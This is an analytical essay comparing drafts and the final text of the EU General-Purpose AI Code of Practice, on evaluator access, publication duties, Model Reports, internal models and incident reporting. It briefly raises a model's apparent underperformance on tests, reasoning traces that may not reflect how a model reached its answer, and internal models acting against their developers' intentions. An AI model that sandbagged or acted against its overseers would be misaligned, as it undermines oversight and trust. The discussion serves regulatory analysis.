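A helpful-only model follows instructions but has not learned to refuse harmful ones. A base model has not had the training that turns it into an assistant. The second draft of this measure mentioned neither, and both are more dangerous if misused than the deployed models that Microsoft had worried about. The drafters dropped a broad word but added a specific demand that was tougher in one respect.

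Signatories also had to give free API credits to assessors doing "non-commercial, legitimate research related to systemic risks", publish their selection criteria, and "contribute to a legal and technical safe harbour regime". They could delay publication by at most 30 days, unless disclosure would significantly increase systemic risks. The measure no longer included bug bounties or a deadline for granting access.

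Microsoft still wanted the whole duty to become voluntary. In its April 2025 submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing and that expert assessors were scarce. The drafters rewrote the duty again but did not make it voluntary.

### What evaluators get under the final text

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues put outside access in Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring a model after release. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to three things.

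The first is the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question. Companies often sell one model in several versions, some cheaper and faster, others with more tools or more time to reason. Researchers who test a weak version learn little about what an attacker could do with the best one. A version that the company uses only internally is not covered, however capable.

Evaluators also get that version's chains of thought, if available. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and some providers hide it from customers. If a model gives a useless answer to a question about growing a virus, for example, its chain of thought may show whether it lacked the knowledge or worked out a good answer but did not give it. Charnock and colleagues explain that this helps evaluators tell refusals and apparent underperformance from the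 real limits of a model's abilities. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

The third is the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, along with any available chains of thought. This version shows what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. Longpre and colleagues observed that outsiders using the ordinary product often can't tell whether the model refused, a separate filter caught the question, or the user interface cut off the answer. Comparing the two versions also shows how much protection the safeguards provide.

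With wider access, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack, and what evaluators learn about weaknesses in the safeguards could leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage such risks with measures like temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and logs of who did what. The final text lets providers choose different security measures, selection criteria and numbers of evaluators for each kind of access.

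Charnock and colleagues would still class this as "black-box" access, because evaluators can send questions and read the outputs but cannot examine the model's internal workings. Measure 3.5 does not mention the deeper access, time, computing power or engineering support that evaluators can get before release. A provider that caps the number of requests could prevent evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically meaningful result. The AI Office would then have to argue that the access was not "adequate", a term the glossary does not define, although it does define "appropriate".

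The final text is somewhat stricter than the third draft for companies that release their models openly. Under the third draft, a company could fulfil the entire measure by fully open-sourcing its model. In the final text, a public download is only one way to provide access, alongside an API, access on the provider's premises and hardware supplied by the provider. On this wording, a company that publishes a model with safeguards but keeps a helpful-only version private would still have to give evaluators access to the helpful-only version.

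### Retaliation and the right to publish

Signatories may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators because of their testing or their publications. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
2. They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do come across such data, they collect only what they need, do not spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
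3. They do not deliberately use the access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten the provider, users or others in the value chain. Disclosure under terms agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the provider's public procedure for disclosing flaws responsibly.

The third draft had four of these conditions. The condition on public safety is new, and it is sensible because evaluators may now be handling a model with few safeguards. The condition on user data is easier to meet than in the third draft, which required the user's explicit consent.

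The final text no longer uses the words "safe harbour". Its ban on legal and technical retaliation covers much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but automatically blocking an account after a string of questions about pathogens may not count as "retaliation". The safe harbour they proposed for accounts would clearly have covered that case.

Under the fifth condition, the provider's disclosure procedure must at least bar it from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If an evaluator reported a flaw on Monday, 1 June 2026, the provider could normally delay publication until about 13 July. The limit would have been 1 July under the third draft and 31 July under the second draft's proposed indicator. The final text allows a longer delay if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the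 risk. A provider could try other grounds, whereas the third draft allowed only one. The measure doesn't specify whether an evaluator may alert the AI Office in the meantime.

The final text loosened the rule on test data. Under the third draft, providers could not store and analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Under the final text, they may access, store and analyse results to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but they may not train models on the test data without permission. This lets a company fix a dangerous flaw quickly, but it also lets the company watch an independent investigation of its own product while the investigation is under way.

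### The second draft and the final text, item by item

| | Second draft, Measure 16.2 | Final text, Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Ensure sufficient exploratory assessment by outsiders | Give an adequate number of evaluators access |
| Deadline for access | 30 days after a request (proposed indicator) | None |
| Versions covered | Deployed models | Most capable version on the market and its least restricted counterpart |
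| Chains of thought | Not mentioned | Included, if available |
| Price of access | Not specified | Free |
| Publication | After 60 days' notice (proposed indicator) | After at most 30 business days, with exceptions |
| Evaluators' reports | Provider includes them in its Model Report | No general duty to include them |
| Bug bounties | Encouraged, with a proposed indicator | One example of a monitoring method |
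| Similarly safe or safer models | No exemption | Exempt |

The 30-day deadline was only a "potential" indicator and never part of the measure itself, so its removal matters less than it might seem. But it would have given the AI Office a standard for judging how quickly providers respond. Under the final text, a provider can leave an application unanswered for months without missing a deadline.

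The change to the basic duty is more fundamental. Exploratory assessment includes looking for dangers nobody has listed yet, and the second draft expressly gave outsiders the task of identifying risks as well as assessing them. In the final text, access is for gathering information about risks the provider has already identified. If an evaluator happens to find a new risk, the provider must take it into account when it next identifies risks, but it need not give anyone access for an open-ended search.

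It also became less certain that findings would reach the regulator. After complaints about paperwork, the third draft made it optional for providers to report consolidated results from these assessments. The final text requires providers to pass on available reports from evaluators involved in the full risk assessment, but not from those who test the model later under Measure 3.5. If a finding were serious enough to undermine the provider's case for the model's safety, the provider would have to update its Model Report. The AI Office may not learn of less serious findings until they are published.

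For the evaluators who are admitted, the final text does improve on the second draft in the kind of access it gives. An evaluator with a helpful-only version of a model and its chains of thought can learn much more about the model's dangerous abilities than one with unlimited access to the ordinary product.

### Who gets in

Providers choose the evaluators. They must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications", which makes it harder to reject a critic without a reason, but they write the criteria and decide how many evaluators are enough. The text gives rejected applicants no right of appeal. During the last drafting round, the European think tank interface called for the AI Office to build a trusted group of assessors through oversight and accreditation. Such a scheme could have given applicants a credential independent of the company they wanted to test, but the final text does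 not include the scheme.

The final text does not make clear whether the ban on retaliation protects people whom a provider has not selected. The ban refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those who receive access under the same measure. A researcher who tests a model through an ordinary paid account could argue for a wider reading, since the glossary defines independence without mentioning selection. The case for a safe harbour had centred on researchers of this kind.

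The exemption for similarly safe or safer models can remove the duty to provide access. Here too, it applies to each risk separately. Neither the second nor the third draft had such an exemption for testing after release. When the exemption applies, outsiders can still buy the ordinary product, but they are not entitled to see its hidden chains of thought or to use a less restricted version.

The exemption is harder to justify after release than before it. It depends on the provider's own judgement that the two models are similar, and an exempt provider does not have to enable outside testing after release, which is one of the few ways to discover that this judgement was wrong.

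## What providers must publish

People who get no access to a model under these rules depend on what its provider publishes about it. The two most important documents are the Framework, a provider's written policy for assessing and reducing systemic risks across all its models, and the Model Report, which covers a single model. Under the final text, the AI Office receives both almost entirely unredacted, so the dispute over publication concerns everyone else, such as scientists, journalists, customers and companies that build on the model.

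### The three drafts

In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, the rule was short and broad. Measure 22 said signatories would offer "appropriate public transparency" by publishing their Framework and their reports on individual models. They could remove information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The drafters justified the duty by "the nascency of the science of assessing and mitigating risks". If nobody yet knows how to measure these risks reliably, it helps when more people can see how companies try to do it.

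The drafters also asked how burdensome the duty would be, since companies already commonly publish model cards or system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, test results and limits. According to the European Commission's second draft, providers replied that publishing the reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the AI Act.

In response, Commitment 21 of the second draft let providers publish their reports "or similar documents (such as model cards or system cards)". This was a concession because a card can be much shorter than a report and the commitment set no minimum contents for it. The drafters presented a second concession, permission to redact sensitive commercial information where the benefit to society was minimal, but the first draft had already contained that rule in almost the same words.

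The second draft also proposed that providers publish their Model Reports, or summaries of them, within five days of a model's release in the EU, and new or updated Frameworks within 15 working days of sending them to the AI Office. With a five-day limit, an expert could have spotted a badly designed test before many products depended on the model. But these deadlines were only potential indicators, and the third draft dropped all indicators.

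The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, made publication conditional. Under Commitment II.16, signatories commit to publishing "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks" from their models, but only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". Measure II.16.1 added that the information should be able to improve public awareness of the risks, society's resilience against them, or their detection. The drafters acknowledged that publishing such documents "already is a common practice in the industry", but added the condition "to better align with the AI Act".

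When the condition was met, a provider could satisfy the measure by publishing its Framework and either the Model Report or a summary of it. The summary had to cover four things:

- the method of the risk assessment, with enough detail to establish that it was rigorous;
- the results;
- the reasons for releasing the model;
- the measures taken to reduce the risks.

The third draft therefore allowed a provider to conclude that it had nothing to publish, which the second draft had not. But if a provider did have to publish, a model card with little detail was no longer enough.

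### Measure 10.2, condition by condition

The final text requires publication "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Providers therefore have to publish only when it is necessary for that purpose, and only as much as is necessary.

Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides what is necessary. The provider therefore decides first, and it need not announce or explain a decision to publish nothing. The Model Report doesn't have to include an explanation either, so the AI Office would have to ask for one. It has some basis for doing so, because Signatories must keep track of key decisions that form part of their risk mitigation and show them to the AI Office on request. The glossary's definition of mitigation covers the measures under Commitment 10, which include publication.

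How often providers must publish depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". On a strict reading, they would hardly ever have to, because a company can nearly always test its own model and install filters without telling the public. On a broader reading, publication is necessary whenever outsiders could find errors, or prepare for dangers, that the company cannot deal with alone. The broader reading fits the text better, because Measure 10.2 exempts similarly safe or safer models, and this exemption would have little purpose if providers of other models rarely had to publish. However, the drafters removed the best support for this reading when they deleted the third draft's list of purposes, which included raising public awareness, something a company can't do without publishing.

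Even when publication is necessary, the provider only has to publish "a summarised version" of each document. For a Model Report, the summary must include "high-level descriptions" of the results and of the safety and security measures. This list no longer includes the method or the reasons for release. Under the glossary, such lists are minimums, so the AI Office could argue that a particular summary must contain more.

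The final text sets no minimum for what a published summary of the Framework must contain. Under the drafts, providers would have published the Framework itself, with redactions. The full Framework must describe the levels of risk at which the provider will add safeguards, and estimate when its models will reach the next level. A summary could leave out these details, which outsiders need to hold a company to its own policy later.

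The final text also lets providers remove more information than the drafts did. All three drafts allowed them to withhold commercial information only if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit for society. The final text allows removals "to protect sensitive commercial information", without requiring this comparison. Suppose a company discovers that its safety filter works poorly in Polish. It could lose customers by publishing this, so it might call the finding commercially sensitive. Under the drafts, it would have had to weigh its losses against the value of the warning to people in Poland. Providers can also now withhold details about safeguards if disclosure would undermine a safeguard's effectiveness, whereas the drafts allowed this only if disclosure would substantially increase systemic risk.

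The exemptions are also new. A provider need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. It need not publish a summary of its Framework if all its models meet that condition. The Framework exemption will probably help few leading companies, since at least one of their models is usually more capable than any model it could be compared with. The Model Report exemption matters more because the reference model may belong to another company or predate the Code, so readers may not find a summary for that model either.

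It is also somewhat unclear whether this exemption covers a model that resembles its predecessor in hacking but is far more dangerous in biology. In the final text, Measure 7.6, on updating reports, requires similarity "for each identified systemic risk", but Measure 10.2 lacks these words. A provider could argue that similarity in hacking therefore exempts it from publishing information about biological risks. That reading would make little sense, and the recital on interpreting the Code in light of its purpose supports the narrower exemption.

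Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for publication. Neither did the third draft, although it specified that the Model Report or its summary would follow the model's release. A provider that publishes its summary six months after the model's release has therefore not missed any deadline, and the AI Office would have to show that earlier publication was necessary. The final text is stricter in one respect, because it expressly extends the duty to updates of Model Reports, while the third draft mentioned updates only for Frameworks.

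### The biology model's report under each text

The biology model from the earlier comparison shows what these differences mean for a reader. Suppose its Model Report contains the following:

- The model answered 71% of questions about failed virus experiments correctly. Specialists averaged 48%.
- The company tested the model ten times on each question with its safeguards switched off, but never checked whether its advice helps people in a real laboratory.
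- A filter stops 98% of dangerous requests. One way of disguising requests gets past it.
- The company released the model because it believes that few people who get past the filter could carry out the laboratory work.

The table below assumes the company publishes as little as each text allows. For the second draft, this means a model card of the kind described in the proposed indicators. For the third draft and the final text, the table also assumes that publication is necessary.

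| What a reader sees | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 71% against 48% | Results, in unspecified detail | Results, in a summary | A general description |
| How the company tested the model | Yes | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| Safeguards | The filter and its 98% success rate | A description | A description | A general description |
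| The disguise that beats the filter | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Reasons for release | Yes | Not required | Yes, in a summary | Not required |
| Time of publication | No deadline | Within five days (proposed) | After release, no deadline | No deadline |

Under the final text, the company could publish two sentences on biological risk, saying that the model outperforms specialists on some virology questions and that a filter blocks harmful requests. A virologist would learn from them that there is a danger but could not judge its size. Under the first or third draft, the virologist would also have learned that the company never ran a laboratory trial and that its decision rested on a belief about how hard the work is. A virologist may know more about both points than the company's staff.

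Under the third draft and the final text, a company could publish nothing if it decided that publication was unnecessary. The second draft would have required the company to publish a model card, although the card's required contents were no better than those of the final text's summary.

### Is publication worth the trouble?

Industry objected to more than the legal basis. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the second draft's public transparency requirements "excessive". It argued that drafting and releasing reports every six months would keep essential staff from their main work, and that disclosing proprietary information could cause economic damage and create security and privacy risks.

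The complaint about workload is a weak objection to publication itself, because providers must write the Model Report for the AI Office anyway and only have to redact or summarise it for the public. The second draft even accepted the cards that companies were already publishing. The security concern is more serious, because publishing how to get past a filter helps attackers, but every version of the duty let providers remove such details. The remaining drawbacks are the risk of revealing too much by mistake and the commercial harm of telling competitors how a company tests and protects its models.

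Critics argue that outside experts cannot check unpublished documents. In its comments on the second draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for providers' risk assessments to be public, which would have meant closing the model-card option. Perhaps the best argument for this request is the drafters' remark that the science is immature. When a field has no settled methods, the reliability of a result depends on how the test was done, and readers who see only a summary without the method have to take the result on trust.

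The AI Office can check the full report, which partly answers this criticism. External evaluators can also test the model. After release, the Code gives them access to the model and its chains of thought, but does not entitle them to see the provider's risk assessment. They can therefore discover that a model is dangerous without knowing whether the provider overlooked the danger or considered and accepted it.

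The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected that the third draft required providers to give risk documentation only to the AI Office. It said that companies building products on someone else's model would therefore have "no transparency into the decisions of model providers", which could make them more hesitant to adopt the technology. This was overstated for the third draft, which required a public summary of the reasons for release whenever publication was necessary. The objection applies better to the final text, which no longer requires the summary to include those reasons. The first draft had named such companies among the readers it was meant to help.

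### A separate set of transparency rules

Some criticism of the Code's transparency concerns the separate transparency chapter, which exempts only certain open-source models. That chapter covers technical documentation, such as a model's architecture, training and energy use. Most of this information goes to the AI Office on request or to companies that build on the model.

In the European Commission's third draft, Measure I.1.2 of this part required providers to publish only contact details that the AI Office and those companies could use to request the documentation, and encouraged providers to consider publishing more. The final chapter keeps this arrangement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

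CAIDP complained that the third draft required providers to disclose only "contact details" and made all meaningful information optional. This is a fair description of what the public would get under Measure I.1.2, the measure CAIDP had in mind. But it is wrong about the draft as a whole, which also required providers of the most capable models to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, or summaries of them.

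Other critics did not clearly separate the two. WITNESS (2025) wrote that the third draft had "heavily eroded transparency provisions", and Hugging Face worried that weaker transparency requirements "overall" would hurt smaller organisations. Both statements are at least partly true of the safety documents, since the third draft made their publication conditional, but neither is good evidence of how much the duty to publish them changed.

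### Does the AI Act allow a duty to publish?

Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires providers to publish safety documents. Lawmakers did require providers to publish a summary of the content used to train the model, under Article 53. The technical documentation required by that article goes to the authorities and to companies that build on the model. None of the four duties in Article 55, which include assessing risks, mentions the public.

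Providers were therefore right that the Act does not spell out what the first draft asked for, but that alone did not rule it out of the Code. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves the means largely open, and publication can be one of them. The Act does not spell out external evaluation either, yet the Commission accepted a Code that requires it. The European consumer organisation BEUC made transparency one of the two main points in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). It accepted that the Act limits the Code but argued that the law "left ample margin" for stronger consumer protection.

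The Commission holds that the Code cannot create obligations beyond the Act. A duty to publish must therefore serve the assessment or mitigation of systemic risk, and general public interest is not enough. This is a reasonable legal explanation for the words "where necessary" in the third draft.

The same explanation doesn't account for most of the later cuts. If publication is necessary so that others can help assess a risk, those people need to know how the provider assessed it, and the Act gives no reason to leave that out. Nor does it explain why the drafters stopped requiring providers to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society. Industry pressure may explain these changes, but Microsoft's detailed submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, contains no objection to the publication duty. Other companies may have objected.

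Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals of public transparency elements. They also complained that the Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full text. The published versions confirm that the duty to publish shrank between March and July 2025, but they don't show whether this happened in the last days or who asked for it.

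## The release decision and the report to the AI Office

When providers have to publish less, oversight depends more on what the AI Office learns and when. No version of the Code let the AI Office veto a release, so the main benefit of receiving a model's report before release would have been time to question weak tests while the company could still change its plans. This time matters most for models that anyone can download, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies.

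### From "ahead of the decisions" to the day of release

Under Sub-Measure 20.3 of the European Commission's first draft, providers would send the AI Office their reports "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before placing a new model on the market. The draft set no minimum number of days, so a report sent the evening before would have complied. Sub-Measure 13.8 required providers to send the same report that they used internally for the decision.

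The drafters dropped both rules five weeks later. Measure 19.4 of the European Commission's second draft made the report due by the time the model went on the market and only "encouraged" providers to share it two weeks earlier. The drafters wrote that they had "clarified" the deadline because providers were concerned that submitting a report might suggest they needed approval before release. But they had changed the deadline, because the report no longer had to be submitted before the release. This reduced protection, though it is hard to tell by how much because the first draft guaranteed no minimum period between the report and the release.

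Sending a report is different from asking for permission, and the drafters could have said so and kept an early deadline. But the first draft had given providers some reason to worry that they would need permission. Its Sub-Measure 14.3 told them to set out when their decisions would "require authorisation" from outsiders such as the AI Office. The measure only required providers to disclose such arrangements, and the second draft stated that they did not need to have any.

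The drafters removed the rule on identical reports for a different reason. Some respondents found the rule onerous and thought it would harm internal decision-making, for example because legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. This is plausible, because people write less freely when they expect a regulator to read their work. However, the rule covered only the report behind a decision, not the research notes that fed into it.

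Suppose the executives who approve the biology model read an internal report in which the safety team asks for another month of testing. Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received that report. Under the final text, the company can write a separate report for the AI Office. This report must describe how the company made the decision, but it could probably omit the safety team's request without clearly breaking the rule. The second draft had at least asked for the reasoning "used to justify a deployment decision". The final text asks for a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, which a company could write for the AI Office after deciding on other grounds.

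The European Commission's third draft also let the AI Office request information from signatories. Commitment II.14 required them to provide clarifications when asked, through further documents or interviews, and did not limit this to models already on sale. The AI Office would often have known whom to ask, because the AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The final text narrows this requirement. Providers must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards ready for the AI Office, but the text no longer mentions interviews.

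The provider's Framework is the one document the AI Office receives before a release under the final text. A provider must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Samwald and colleagues give the provider five business days after approval to let the AI Office see the unredacted Framework. Officials can therefore read the provider's general policy about a week before release, but not the results for the model itself.

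### What the Model Report contains

The final text is much more specific about the report than the first two drafts. Under Measures 7.1 to 7.5, the Model Report must include:

- a description of the model, how the company built it, how people have used it and how they are expected to use it;
- the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything);
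- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the estimated risks, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the methods, the scoring and any comparison with human performance;
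- the safeguards and their limitations, and the kinds of attackers the company's security should withstand;
- any available reports by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops the provider from choosing flattering examples. The samples can help officials see whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a software error cut off its answers. If such an error affected one run in five, five samples would reveal it about 67% of the time, but if it affected one run in twenty, they would reveal it only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of additional samples. The reporting rules in the first two drafts did not require any samples.

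In the report, the provider must also describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies. It must report developments that change the overall risk landscape, such as a training method that makes it easier to spread training across many sites, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. Under the second draft, the provider had to give only high-level details of algorithmic and other improvements.

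The first draft called for each report to include the results of a review of its findings, which outsiders would carry out at higher levels of severity. The final text has no direct counterpart to this. It also lets smaller companies give less detail, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary.

The final text is therefore stricter than the early drafts about what the report must contain. An official could use the report to check most of the company's reasoning, which makes the late deadline more regrettable.

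### Redactions, delays and updates

Providers may redact the AI Office's copy of the Model Report only where a national security law that applies to them requires it, not to protect commercial secrets. This exception could affect the most sensitive parts of a report. If a government tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons and classifies the results, the company may be legally unable to pass them on. The exception also covers the secrecy laws of countries outside the EU, such as the United States. The corresponding provisions in the first two drafts did not contain it.

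A provider that uses the extra 15 business days for good-faith cases must submit without delay an interim report with the justification, the account of the decision and the information on the wider risk landscape. It can submit the evaluation results, the samples and the description of the safeguards later. For about three weeks, officials may know why the provider considers its model safe without having the evidence to check this. The provider must still finish the risk assessment before the release.

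Suppose, for example, that a company lets its staff use a new model from 1 April 2026 and releases it on Monday, 1 June. The table shows what information the AI Office would have about the model's risks if the company sent everything as late as allowed and, under the final text, used the extra 15 days.

| | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April, before staff use begins | Report, if this counts as a deployment decision | Nothing | Nothing |
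| 31 May, the day before release | Report | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 June, release | Report | Report | Interim report |
| 22 June | Report | Report | Full report |

After release, the question is how often the provider must look again. The first two drafts required it to reassess a model at least every six months. The drafters removed this fixed cycle from the third draft "to ensure the Code does not create unnecessary work" and relied on more flexible triggers instead. The final text combines the two approaches. A provider must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined, for instance by a serious incident, new tools for the model or better test methods. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless:

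- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month; or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

The six-monthly duty is stricter than the third draft's triggers alone but looser than the cycle in the first two drafts. A model that stays the same can become more dangerous as users discover new ways around its safeguards. The first draft would have required the provider to rerun the relevant tests whether or not it noticed this, but the final text requires that only if the provider notices that something has undermined its earlier assessment.

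The provider must complete these triggered updates within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving them. But if the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish both the new assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model.

### When a provider must not proceed

The report documents a decision that the Code also regulates directly. Measure 14 of the first draft required providers to write down the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model, and what would then allow them to continue. This could be better safeguards or "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". A provider could therefore have crossed its own limit and still released the model by arguing that the benefits were large enough.

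Commitment 13 of the second draft removed this option. Once a company had decided not to proceed, its procedure for resuming had to include appropriate safeguards and then any assessments needed to show that the risks were below an unacceptable level. The draft still encouraged companies to consider a model's benefits in their reports. Like the first draft, it mainly set out rules for companies to put in their Frameworks.

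In the third draft, Commitment II.5 required providers to compare the results of their analysis with acceptance criteria they had set beforehand, and to use the comparison "to inform the decision". Under the more direct Measure 4.2 of the final text, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

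The provider must also apply a safety margin, so it can't accept a model just because its measured score falls slightly below the limit. The margin has to allow for tests that missed some of the model's capabilities, for capabilities that improve after the assessment, and for safeguards that users get around.

But the company sets that limit. It must define measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached, for the specified systemic risks, which every signatory must assess. The tiers must be based at least on the model's capabilities, and the company must justify how its use of them ensures that the risks are acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe and does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release. One company could set its limit at a model that helps trained biologists make a virus more deadly, and another at a model that lets a beginner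 make one from scratch. If their models were identical, the first company might have to stop while the second went ahead, and both could be following the Code.

The second draft would have limited this freedom. It required an unacceptable tier for each identified risk and called for the tiers to be, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Companies were to follow AI Office guidance, where it existed, when setting the unacceptable tier. The final text has no rule on comparability and does not explicitly require an unacceptable tier, although a company can hardly explain how it uses its tiers without saying at what level of risk it would stop. Companies can still be held to AI Office guidance on the Act, because a recital requires the Code to be read in line with that guidance.

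*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve providers' policies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively. If each company accepts whatever its rivals have already released, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them. Measure 4.1 does not expressly forbid such a criterion. The AI Office could still object, but it would itself have to argue that matching a rival's risk does not make the risk acceptable.

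The same assessment found that companies tended to commit to "developing" safeguards rather than specifying them in advance. The final text allows this, because a Framework needs only "a high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. Under the first two drafts, companies would also have stated where suitable safeguards did not exist yet. This would have given the AI Office early warning that a company was approaching a level of risk the company did not know how to handle.

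A company can also revise its criteria. It must explain how and why it changed the Framework and give the AI Office access within five business days. The rule that a company must approve its Framework two weeks before a release clearly applies to the first version, but the text does not specify whether it also applies to later updates. A company that finds its new model over the limit might therefore raise the limit, justify the change and release the model within days. The revised criteria would still have to ensure that the risks were acceptable, but the AI Office might see the new limit only after the release.

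Measure 4.2 is stricter than the first two drafts once a limit exists. It is a direct prohibition that covers development and use as well as release, with no separate exception for cost-benefit analysis. It is looser than the second draft about where the limit should be. The change is an improvement for a company with cautious criteria, but the rule may never restrict a company whose criteria are lax.

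### Models that stay inside the company

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its developers' intentions while connected to their computer systems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) points out that leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

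The first draft had the broadest reporting requirement. Signatories would have had to write a report for every model with systemic risk they developed, whether or not they meant to sell it, and the AI Office would have received each report before the development and deployment decisions it covered.

Measure 6.3 of the second draft was the clearest about internal use. Before deploying a model "internally or externally", a provider had to assess its systemic risks, with a focus on model evaluations and safeguards. Measure 6.4 required the provider to repeat the assessment at least every six months. But the draft required a Model Report only for models placed on the EU market. A provider could also choose not to notify the AI Office of a model if it had strong reason to believe it would not place the model on that market. The drafters explained that companies might train some models solely for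 internal purposes or as preliminary experiments. A company would therefore have had to test its internal model thoroughly, but the AI Office might not have known that the model existed.

The third draft replaced the explicit rule on internal deployment with checks at milestones during development, such as when a company gives more people access to a model or connects it to the internet. At each milestone, the company also had to ask whether the model might reach a tier for which it lacked adequate safeguards before the next milestone. If so, the company had to put those safeguards in place first.

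Under the final text, a provider must carry out the full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and again when certain grounds for updating the Model Report arise. At other times, it must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at appropriate trigger points, such as a set amount of training or a change in who can use the model. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the standards in Appendix 3, which include external evaluation. If the results are concerning, the provider must test more thoroughly or carry out the full risk assessment.

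The rule on acceptable risk covers internal models, since Measure 4.2 applies to "use" and the glossary defines this as use "by the Signatory or other actors". It is less clear how much evidence a company needs before its own staff start using a model. A company can reasonably read the text as letting it decide on the evidence it has at that stage, because the drafters would otherwise have had little reason to tie the full process to market placement and allow lighter tests at other times. A strict reader could still conclude that much of the full assessment has to come first, since the decision must take into account the information from identifying and analysing the risks.

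Suppose a company builds a model that is far better than any on the market at writing software and designing new AI models, and decides never to release it. Its engineers use thousands of copies to develop the next generation. Under the final text, the company must keep the model secure, run the lighter tests and stop using it if the risks are unacceptable by the company's own criteria. Because the company never places the model on the market, it doesn't have to send the AI Office a Model Report on it or bring in an external evaluator. The duty to update a report when the case for a model's safety weakens doesn't apply either, because there is no report.

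The AI Office could still infer that a powerful internal model exists or is on its way. The company must estimate in its Framework when it will "have" a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, and it can have a model without releasing it. If the company sells other models, its reports on them must also describe how more advanced ones may differ and whether it plans to use AI to develop them further. The first draft went further. Its Sub-Measure 20.4 would have required companies to notify the AI Office if they had strong reason to believe that a substantial systemic risk might materialise. The second draft still mentioned such notifications in its introduction to the topic but had no measure requiring them, and the final text has no general equivalent for models that stay inside the company.

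The AI Act is an uncertain basis for stronger rules. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and use as well as from its release, which supports rules on internal models. But the article applies to providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. The Code does not settle whether the company then owes the same duties for a separate model that it never sells.

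## Reporting of serious incidents

Providers use Model Reports to describe what they expect their models to do, and incident reports to inform the AI Office of what has actually gone wrong, including with models that seemed safe beforehand. As of July 2025, when the final text came out, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

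Because the duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, the drafters only had to settle the details. They noted "broad-based agreement across stakeholders" that incident reporting was important, and they made the rules stricter in almost every round. The main exception to this tightening concerns near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Commitment 9 of the final text does not exempt similarly safe or safer models, although smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting, according to a recital.

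### Which events count

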